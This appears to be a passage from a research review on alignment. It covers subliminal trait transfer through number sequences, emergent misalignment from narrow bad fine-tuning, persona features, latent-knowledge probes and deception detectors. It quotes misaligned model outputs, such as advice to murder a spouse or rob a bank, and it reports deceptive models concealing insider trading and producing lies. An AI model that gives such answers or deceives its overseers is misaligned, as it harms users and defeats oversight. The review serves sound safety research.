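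Collecting new comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, avoids having to name the cause in advance. Once a policy starts writing long, empty answers, raters choose good ones over them, which breaks the correlation between length and quality. This works for any shortcut whose results people can recognise as bad. It would not have exposed the gripper that only appeared to hold the object, because the judges could not tell the difference until the researchers added lines that showed depth.

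## What language models pick up from training text that its readers miss

Developers also convey what they want by fine-tuning a language model on example texts. People can read these texts before training and remove anything objectionable, but experiments since 2025 show that even careful readers can misjudge what a model will learn. Some texts contain patterns that nobody can see, and others have effects that readers did not expect.

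### A love of owls passed on through numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that one language model can pass a trait to another through text unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning, and Nature published the work in April 2026. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (the teacher) to have a favourite animal or tree and had it write sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 (the student) on the numbers alone. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite.

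The filters leave very little that a reader could object to. In a replication reported in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told the teacher that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists such as "378, 232, 489, 550". A program discarded every answer that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators. The student trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers and never saw the instruction about cats. The researchers then asked the student 50 questions, such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

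Harmful traits can spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues also used a teacher that gave malicious answers, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave some harmful answers. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, it replied, "The best solution is to murder him in his sleep", which Live Science used as the title of its article.

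### Why imitation moves the student towards the teacher

A short calculation shows why this can happen when both models start from the same weights. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set it out as follows. Suppose that acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by Δ_T. Let J be the table of slopes that gives the effect of a small change in each weight on each output, for the inputs used to train the student. If the change is small, the gap between the models' outputs is

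teacher's outputs − student's outputs ≈ J Δ_T

The student now takes one training step, of size η, to reduce half the squared gap. That step changes its weights by

Δ_S ≈ η Jᵀ J Δ_T

To compare the directions of the two changes, we multiply them weight by weight and add up the products. This is their inner product:

Δ_T · Δ_S ≈ η × (J Δ_T) · (J Δ_T) = η × (length of J Δ_T)²

A squared length is never negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's change. The inner product of the two is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on the outputs the student imitates. The calculation doesn't depend on what the inputs are about, so it applies to lists of numbers as well as to conversations about owls.

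Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, with a number output of u + 2v and an owl output of u. Training the teacher to like owls raises u by 1, which also raises its number output by 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, a student that starts from the same weights as the teacher and imitates only its number output raises u by 0.1 and v by 0.2. The student's owl output therefore rises by 0.1, although nobody trained it on owls. A student with a different starting point might have a number output of 2v − u. Training it to raise that output would lower u, and therefore its owl output.

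Under this result, a student can still move towards the teacher overall without acquiring a particular trait. Suppose the owl output is 3u − 2v and the teacher's training raises both weights by 1, so that its owl output rises by 1. If the student's first step raises u by 0.3 and v by 0.6, its owl output falls by 0.3. The guarantee is stronger if the teacher acquired the trait in a single small training step. To first order, the student's step then cannot make the student worse at whatever the teacher was trained to do. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case and shows that the guarantee is no longer exact when training takes many steps.

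The calculation also covers only small changes. Zhang and Chen found that students of small image classifiers learned more as the teacher moved away from the shared starting point, but less once it moved too far. The outputs the student imitates must reflect the relevant change, too. In another experiment, Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse pictures of trousers and sandals, and had a student imitate only the teacher's outputs for handwritten digits. A small, simple network passed on about 41% of the confusion, while two convolutional networks passed on practically none.

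### Whether traces of the trait survived the filters

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filters missed meaningful references to the trait, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which trait they came from. This does not fully answer her objection, because a model can learn from patterns in training that it cannot identify when asked.

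Experiments with different base models are a better test of whether the numbers contain a meaningful reference to owls. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurs mainly when teacher and student are built on the same model, whereas a student built on another model trained on wide-ranging text should also pick up a meaningful reference. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers within the answers also destroys the signal, even though a meaningful number such as 666 would survive shuffling.

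Some models learn poorly even from numbers they generated themselves, so when a model fails to learn from another model's numbers, the cause may not be a difference between the two models. Experiments with small image classifiers avoid this difficulty. Zhang and Chen gave a network ten outputs for the ten digits and six spare outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher to recognise digits, then trained the student to match only the teacher's spare outputs on random noise. The student became nearly as good as the teacher at recognising digits, although it was never trained on images of them. Digits that slipped past a filter can't explain this result, because the noise contained none. Li, Ying and colleagues found that this kind of transfer requires the teacher and student to have the same starting weights.

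So surviving references cannot explain the effect in general, although they may have contributed to it in some experiments. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that traced the signal to the rare positions in the text where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Excluding those positions from training removed most of the effect.

### How easily the effect disappears

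In Cloud and colleagues' main experiment, the teacher got its preference from an instruction, which did not change its weights, so the calculation above does not apply directly. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such cases in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They compared a model's activations with and without an instruction to love cats. The average difference is a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that can be added to the activations to change behaviour. Adding it to a teacher without the instruction was enough to pass the preference on to the student. Removing it from a teacher with the instruction prevented nearly all of this transfer.

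The student's activations shifted in much the same direction during training, and reversing the shift removed more than half of the acquired preference. Blank and colleagues also tested 16 animals. For four of them, adding the steering vector did not change the model's stated favourite, and students did not acquire those four preferences either. The vector changes which numbers the model writes as well as which animals it names, but its effect on numbers differs between models. Adding a trait's vector to OLMo made it worse at predicting numbers that Qwen wrote with the same trait.

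In open models, the effect depends heavily on the training method. Developers often fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two much smaller tables to each table of weights. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, LoRA of rank 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, but neither transferred when they trained all the weights.

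The wording around the numbers also mattered. In one experiment, a student model's answers named wolves 50% of the time when the questions came with the same standard instruction as the training examples, but only 13% of the time without it. The rate before training was about 9%.

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA. This seems fair for the open language models they tested, but the digit classifiers show the effect without LoRA. The effect was also strong and consistent in GPT-4.1, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how its service fine-tuned that model. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent, the method assumed in the calculation above, did not pass on preferences in language models, because a few very large gradients swamped the weak signal. The calculation gives the direction of the student's first step, but that step may be too small to matter.

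### Narrow bad examples and broad bad conduct

Unlike the patterns in subliminal learning, which readers cannot see, insecure code is visible to any programmer, but training a model on it can still have a surprising effect. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment.

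Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced this and extended it to other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. They fine-tuned models on these answers, tested them on 44 unrelated questions, and counted responses that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers produced broad misalignment in every field, but training on correct ones did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

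Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones, perhaps partly because the test did not count absurd or satirical answers as misaligned. Misalignment also appeared when the researchers replaced the example answers with a score that rewarded wrong ones. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so the broader misalignment probably draws on something the model had already learned.

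Other models respond the same way. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Only some of the training data needs to be bad. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong or 75% of the code was insecure.

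This misalignment can be easy to undo. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment of the model trained on insecure code to 0.1%. Correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, but the model retrained this way was more likely to keep writing insecure code.

### Features for a kind of character

Wang and colleagues wanted to find out what training on wrong answers had changed inside GPT-4o, so they used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most after the training, and tested whether adding or subtracting each one changed the model's behavior.

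Ten features had especially strong effects. The strongest, named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on passages in which morally questionable characters speak. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers. Its increase after training also distinguished every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Several of the others responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

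This suggests how the misconduct spreads to other subjects. Text written by people contains many kinds of characters, and a model learns to imitate them all. When developers train it on bad advice, strengthening the features for a malicious or sarcastic character makes that advice more probable and so lowers the loss. Those features also affect what the model writes about money, politics and marriage.

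Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Adding a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

The steering experiments are good evidence that these features influence behavior, but they do not show that one malicious character explains all the misconduct, because different training sets produced different kinds. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control. Those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice, and no single feature reproduced either pattern.

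### The same data with a different purpose

If a model learns a character from bad examples, an innocent reason for the examples should change what it learns. Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code caused much less misalignment when the users in the examples asked for the code for educational purposes.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this into a training method. In their simplest experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. Without changing the answers, they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each one. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English, often in capitals. When they trained with an instruction about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without them.

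Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model less. Suppose the model normally gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01, but 0.95 after the instruction. As in the earlier example of gradient starvation, the push towards Spanish is proportional to 1 minus this probability, so it falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The capitals are as surprising as before, so the model still learns them.

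Tan and colleagues then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples. The resulting model still wrote insecure code but was far less misaligned elsewhere. An instruction that described the subtle errors in the code also worked, but a very similar one that mentioned only writing code did not, so the effect depends on what the instruction means. A second study, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that an instruction's effect on the original model predicts its effect in training. An instruction that produces the trait too strongly can push the trained model in the opposite direction.

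The method may hide a trait rather than prevent it. The treated models still showed broad misalignment when given some instructions about writing code that did not call for it. Tan and colleagues suggest that the models may learn to show the trait only in certain contexts. A developer who tested such a model only under ordinary instructions could miss the trait.

### Invisible patterns and unexpected effects

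Patterns that readers cannot see require different precautions from visible ones with unexpected effects. A reader who knows about emergent misalignment can remove insecure code or explain its purpose. But knowing that a list of numbers can pass on a teacher model's preference for owls does not help a reader find and remove the pattern responsible. Many networks can learn the non-robust features in images, which are also invisible to people, whereas the patterns in the numbers mostly affect only students that share the teacher's starting point. Rewriting the numbers with an unrelated model should therefore remove much of the risk. Rewriting would not help with bad advice, because it affects many different models.

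Developers often train new models on text written by earlier models from the same family, and subliminal learning is most likely under these conditions. If the earlier model is misaligned, its harmless-looking answers could pass some of the misalignment to the new model.

Some visible patterns in training text seem so harmless that even an informed reader would probably leave them in. Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 became somewhat misaligned when trained on answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not when the tastes were popular. Nief and colleagues mention a study in which models trained on old bird names sometimes wrote as if they lived in the century the names came from. Even training for a desirable trait can have side effects. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*,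 cite evidence that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Since reading the data is not enough, researchers have tried to predict its effects from a model's activations. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used training sets that looked unrelated to pandas, the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan or New York, but were designed to change a model's preference for one of them. Keyword searches and GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in the sets. The researchers then ran each set through the model before training it on them, averaged the activations, and added a multiple of that average to the model's activations while it answered questions. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

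| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close. The third is in the right direction but far too small, and the fourth is in the wrong direction. Training on ordinary comparison data also reduced the preference for New York, to 0.8%, so something other than the hidden pattern caused most of that fall. The researchers tried several multiples of the average and reported the best result, so a developer who did not know the outcome would probably do worse.

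Liu and colleagues tested predictions on a larger scale. They trained models to follow one value at a time, for 49 values, and measured the effect on 66 values in situations where two of them conflicted. If a model first followed a value in a share a of cases and later in a larger share a′, the effect was

(a′ − a) / (1 − a)

A rise from 60% to 80% scores 0.5 because it closes half the remaining gap to 100%. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted these effects, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the activations they produced in the untrained model predicted them better, with a correlation of 0.45. That is strong enough to help find pairs of values to check, but too weak to predict reliably what will happen to any one pair. A program compared the descriptions, so the 0.05 does not measure how well people would predict the effects.

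Developers can also run a small trial and inspect the resulting model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that the "toxic persona" feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model's answers to their 44 test questions still showed no misalignment. They had identified this feature by studying models known to be misaligned, so it is unclear whether the same approach would reveal a kind of misconduct nobody had thought to test for.

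## Whether a model contains the concept people meant, and whether it can be found

If examples don't reliably convey what people want, researchers might look for the intended concept inside a model that has already learned it. A model that predicts human writing well probably has to encode what people mean by words such as "honest" and "harmful". If researchers could locate those concepts, they could check the model's behaviour against them or train it to act on them. This works only if the model has learned the concept people meant rather than a close substitute, and if researchers can tell which they have found.

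### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has given the most developed argument that models will learn the right concepts. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, splits the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary holds all the information that matters far away from the system.
- Human compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
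- Convergence: many kinds of learner come to use roughly the same summaries.

For example, a gear contains a huge number of atoms, but anyone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only its angle of rotation. If "tree" and "person" are summaries of this kind, learning them would help a network with limited capacity, even without labels.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes the idea exact. A latent variable is a quantity that a learner uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. It is natural if the observations are independent of one another once its value is known (mediation), and if each observation alone is enough to determine it (redundancy). The paper's standard example is a gas at equilibrium, where the observations are the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of the gas.

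| Candidate variable | Makes the chunks independent? | Can be recovered from either chunk? |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | yes | yes |
| Exact state of the first chunk | yes | no |
| Whether the temperature is above 20 °C | no | yes |

Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, and each has a latent variable that makes the observations independent once its value is known. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whichever such variable Bob has. Either observation alone determines Alice's variable, so the observations share that information. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it determines Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural variables have this guarantee. Bob could use either observation as his latent variable, so each observation alone must determine Alice's.

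The result also holds approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias. The median of a batch shows whether heads or tails came up more often, and if every bias is equally likely, the two medians agree about 98% of the time. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the bias can nearly always work out the median.

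Wentworth and Lorell note that a natural latent variable does not always exist. The guarantee also doesn't limit how complicated the function from Bob's variable to Alice's can be, so a concept could be present in a network but very hard to find. And it is unclear whether human wants meet the redundancy condition. A single chocolate bar does not reveal what the woman in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem wants. Two large libraries might each reveal a good deal about what people want, but they most directly show what people say they want and approve of, mistakes included.

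Commenters on Wentworth's post objected that even people differ in their concepts. Traditional Polynesian sailors navigate by imagining a reference island and tracking its position against the stars, and Western anthropologists found this method very hard to understand. Another commenter thought "tree" was more likely to be a natural abstraction than "justice", which may depend on instincts peculiar to human evolution. Wentworth replied that not every mind uses every natural abstraction, and that people who live near the equator may have no concept of snow. He claims that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so no rival concept lies arbitrarily close to "snow". This would explain how people learn a word from a few examples.

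If concepts are discrete, rough data about what people want would be enough to pick out the right one, unless another concept agrees with it in nearly every case. "Is true" and "looks true to a careful rater" are different concepts that agree this often.

### Alignment by default

Wentworth has also described how a model might come to pursue human values without any special technique, which is called alignment by default. In his scenario, a network first learns to predict unlabelled data and, in doing so, acquires a simple internal representation of human values. Developers then train it on data about what people want. These data are always an imperfect stand-in for human values, but if they are noisy enough, the real values may fit them about as well as the process that produced them does. The network can then do well in training by using the concept it already has.

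This requires data good enough to point to human values but too poor to reveal how raters make their mistakes, and Wentworth concedes that such data may not exist. Wentworth put the chance that a broad class of predictive systems would represent human values simply at about 70%, and the chance that the second step would then work at 10–20%. The overall estimate was about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. Wentworth later became more confident that the things people care about, such as other people, are natural abstractions, but was less sure that values themselves are.

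Earlier results suggest that the second step gets harder as data accumulate. In Marty and colleagues' compression account, having more examples can justify a more complicated rule. With enough comparisons, a detailed model of the raters, including their mistakes, would predict the labels better than human values would.

### How alike networks' representations are

Researchers can test part of the convergence claim by comparing networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The paper compares vision networks with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions.

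For each picture, they listed the k pictures that the vision network represented as most similar to it, with k = 10. They made a second list from the captions that the language model represented as most similar to that picture's caption. The score is the average overlap:

score = average over all pictures of (number of items on both lists / k)

Language models that predicted text better tended to have higher scores. The highest was only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. With 1,024 pictures, though, chance would give only about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong or weak agreement.

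They suggest three causes of convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and all networks prefer simple solutions. The preference for simple solutions could also make networks agree on a shortcut, much as the networks Shah and colleagues studied all relied on the same simple feature.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) narrows the hypothesis considerably. It shows that common similarity scores rise with a network's size even when there is no real similarity. Wide networks have many dimensions, and some of these match by chance when the number of examples is limited. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so a high score by chance is more likely.

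To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures, and recomputed the best match many times. If τ is the score that only 5% of these comparisons exceed, the calibrated score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. An observed score of 0.4 with τ = 0.3 becomes 0.14.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all pairs of items. Calibration reduced its correlation with language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are close together, but not on the overall arrangement.

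*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison mixes two questions, because the neighbour score looks only at nearby items and ignores exact distances, while CKA looks at the overall arrangement and depends on exact distances. The paper therefore compares the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network, which describes the overall arrangement without using exact distances. After calibration, agreement on these links also rose with the models' ability. When the distances had to match closely too, agreement weakened and the trend flattened, both among neighbours and overall. So networks seem to agree much more on which things are related than on how closely.

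One weakness of the neighbour score is that, with only 1,024 pictures, two networks may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with larger collections. For one vision network and one language model, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. In a large collection, a vision network may match a picture of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the caption with one about the same make of car. Agreement between two vision networks or two language models stayed stable as the collection grew.

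Keeping k at ten makes the test stricter as the collection grows. When Koepke and colleagues instead set k to 1% of the collection, the score for pictures and text stayed stable too. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the detail within them differently.

Koepke and colleagues also found that the link between ability and agreement weakens for newer language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean*, traced this partly to the captions. The correlation between agreement and a language model's score on a general-knowledge test was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Agreement did not correlate significantly with skill at mathematical problems.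 On datasets with good captions, agreement between a vision model and a language model was above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between two models of the same kind.

These scores again came from collections of 1,024 pairs, so they mainly measure agreement on broad categories. Such agreement may be enough to tell cows from camels, but it is weak evidence that networks share the fine distinctions human intentions often depend on, such as the difference between a true answer and a convincing one.

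Even untrained models can score high on similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models on 800 reasoning problems. Trained models had an average similarity (CKA) of 0.612, but models with random weights scored 0.864, so a high score can come from similar designs processing the same input. Trained models also resembled each other more on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), although mathematics showed the opposite pattern. Network size inflates CKA, so the exact figures are less informative than the high scores of untrained models.

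### Agreement with people

Direct comparisons with people are more encouraging than these disputes might suggest, at least for ordinary objects. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction*, gave the language model LLaMA3-70B only text descriptions of objects and recorded its activations just before it named each one. They used these activations to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out when shown pictures. The predictions were right 63.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 48.1% for an older method that represents each word by the words that appear near it. Because people's choices are inconsistent, no method could score above about 67.7%, so the predictions covered nearly 90% of the range between guessing and the best possible score.

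Language models also learn some of the structure of perception. Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that the distances between colours in models trained on text resemble those people perceive. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share subtle distinctions that match human judgements. This seems to conflict with the findings of Koepke and colleagues about fine detail.

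These studies compare models with people directly. Agreement among models is a poor substitute, because models can share features that people lack, such as the non-robust features that help adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks can also become more alike without becoming more like a brain, as Qian and colleagues' comparison with monkeys showed. And because developers tend to use similar designs and train on much the same human pictures and text, two models that agree don't provide independent evidence about the structure of the world.

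*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a weaker alternative to Wentworth's hypothesis, based on an analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes separately because both have to swim fast. But the shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which have none, hunt in the same water with quite different bodies. Concepts may likewise converge only among learners with similar designs and data. They may also match in ordinary cases but differ in extreme or deliberately chosen ones, as when a tiny change to a picture of an apple makes a network classify it as a toaster. If a model's concept of goodness is like this, it could match people's in almost every conversation and still fail when a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest on it.

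It can also be unclear what a representation is about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on a problem posed by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but also occurs when they see a horse in poor light. The state could represent "dog" and be wrong about the horse, or it could represent "dog or horse in poor light" and be right both times. Knowing how often it occurs with each animal isn't enough to tell which it represents. Landau and Keren argue that similarity scores have the same limitation, and that researchers need to examine what the rest of the system uses a state for. In a language model, a state that is active for both true statements and convincing false ones could be a fallible representation of truth or an accurate representation of what people believe.

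### What is true and what a person would conclude

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu pose a research problem based on this ambiguity. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's cameras will show after a sequence of actions. A second, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, a person watching the video would not notice the theft, but the predictor may encode it.

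People train the reporter on cases they have labelled. At least two kinds of reporter could do well on these. A direct translator converts what the predictor encodes about the diamond into an answer. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ when people are mistaken, as the judges were about the gripper that only appeared to hold an object.

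Suppose people label 10,000 cases and the thief fools them in 100. If each reporter assigns its answer a probability of 0.99, the human simulator's average loss is 0.010, because it matches every label. The direct translator's average loss is 0.056, because it gives the correct answer in the 100 cases where the label is wrong. Training therefore favours the human simulator. If developers remove every case that might have fooled people, the two losses are equal, and which reporter they get depends on which is easier to learn.

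A preference for simplicity doesn't clearly help either. If the predictor represents the vault very differently from how people do, translating its representation could be complicated. A human simulator needs a model of a person, and a predictor that has to forecast people's actions may already contain one. Christiano and colleagues considered many training methods, including penalties for complexity and help from other AI systems, and for each looked for a situation in which it would still produce a human simulator. They found no method that they were confident would always avoid producing one.

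This standard is deliberately harsh, so the problem does not show that human simulators are likely in practice. But there is a particular reason to expect language models to represent human judgements. To predict what people write about trees, a model must represent what they will take for a tree, including a convincing plastic one. Information about whether the object is really a tree improves prediction only when the difference later affects the text, for instance when someone tries to prune it. A model may well represent both what people believe and what is true, especially since people often write about mistakes they have discovered.

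### Knowing a concept and pursuing it

Even a model that represents exactly what people mean by "kindness" might not act on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this on If Anyone Builds It, the website of their 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligent AI. They agree that training on human data makes a model more likely to care about human concepts, but think this helps very little. A model learns facts about the word "kindness" because they help it predict text, while its behaviour comes from a tangle of mechanisms that training happened to produce. Some of these mechanisms may involve concepts loosely related to kindness. They argue that for the outcome to be good, a superintelligent system would have to care about the right things in exactly the right way, and that this is a narrow target.

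The first part of the argument is that a model can encode a goal without relying on it. The experiments with CoinRun agents and the film-review classifier support this.

The second part, that human concepts will have little influence on what a model pursues, is more doubtful for current models. The "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o corresponds to a type of character that people recognise, and it influenced the model's behaviour across many subjects. So at least some human concepts strongly affect what such models do. But Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with much more capable systems, where these concepts may not match people's closely enough to be safe.

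### Looking for truth without labels

One way to avoid training a human simulator is to find truth in a model's activations without using human labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method for this called contrast-consistent search, which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

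The method turns each question into two statements, one that answers "yes" (x⁺) and one that answers "no" (x⁻), and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average activation from each group, so that a probe cannot simply detect the word "yes". It then trains a linear probe p, which outputs a probability, to minimise the average of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when either probability is near zero, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

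| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows have the same loss, so the method cannot distinguish truth from falsehood without further information, much as behaviour alone could not distinguish a goal from its opposite. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. They also stayed accurate when a prompt was meant to elicit wrong answers, which suggests that they were detecting something other than the model's upcoming output.

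But truth is not the only property that is consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. Take any property h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question mentions a banana. Let the probe output

p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h

A probe for bananas achieves a perfect score because its two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, which makes both terms of the loss zero.

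A real probe can use only what it can read from the activations, so the proof does not show which property it will find. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probe then tended to separate the prompts by the added word instead of by whether the review was favourable. When they added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, the probe tended to predict that opinion. They conclude that such methods find whichever consistent feature is most prominent in the activations, and argue that other methods based on consistency will probably have the same problem.

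A feature's prominence in a network is a poor guide to whether it is what people meant, since easy features take up more of the network's representation than equally useful hard ones. The Alice experiment is also a small version of the human simulator problem. A well-informed person's beliefs are nearly as consistent as the truth, and they may be more prominent in text written by people.

### Probes trained with labels

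Researchers can instead train a probe on statements whose truth they know and hope it works on others. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then trained probes on prompts where the models answered truthfully. On prompts with Bob, the best method closed 89% of the gap between the scores for truthful and untruthful prompts. When the new questions were also harder than those used to train the probe, it closed 75%.

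This is good evidence that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one, and that a probe can sometimes recover the right answer. But these models had probably learned the right answers before a short round of fine-tuning trained them to answer differently for Bob. We can infer less from this result about a model whose representation of truth reflected human mistakes from the beginning.

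Probes for dishonest intent have also done well in some tests. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and tested them in other situations, such as one where the model concealed insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary, unrelated conversations, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive answers, but they judged it too weak to be a robust defence. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe with these error rates would raise about ten false alarms for every deception it caught.

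Other studies have found much less transfer. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. The directions for different tasks had little in common, and a probe trained on one task did not transfer to others. In *LLM Knowledge Is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements without changing their meaning, such as by adding typos. True and false statements became harder to separate as the wording became less like the model's training text.

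*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) collects 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models. The detectors it tested, including probes, consistently missed certain kinds of lie, especially those that nobody could identify from the transcript alone. A probe would be most useful for these lies, since a person reading the transcript could catch the others.

Transfer between models has been modest too. Usama and Chang trained probes to predict from one language model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied them to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information the probes used changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers. This fits Tiwari and colleagues' finding that a truth probe is only a rough guide to which features a model uses.

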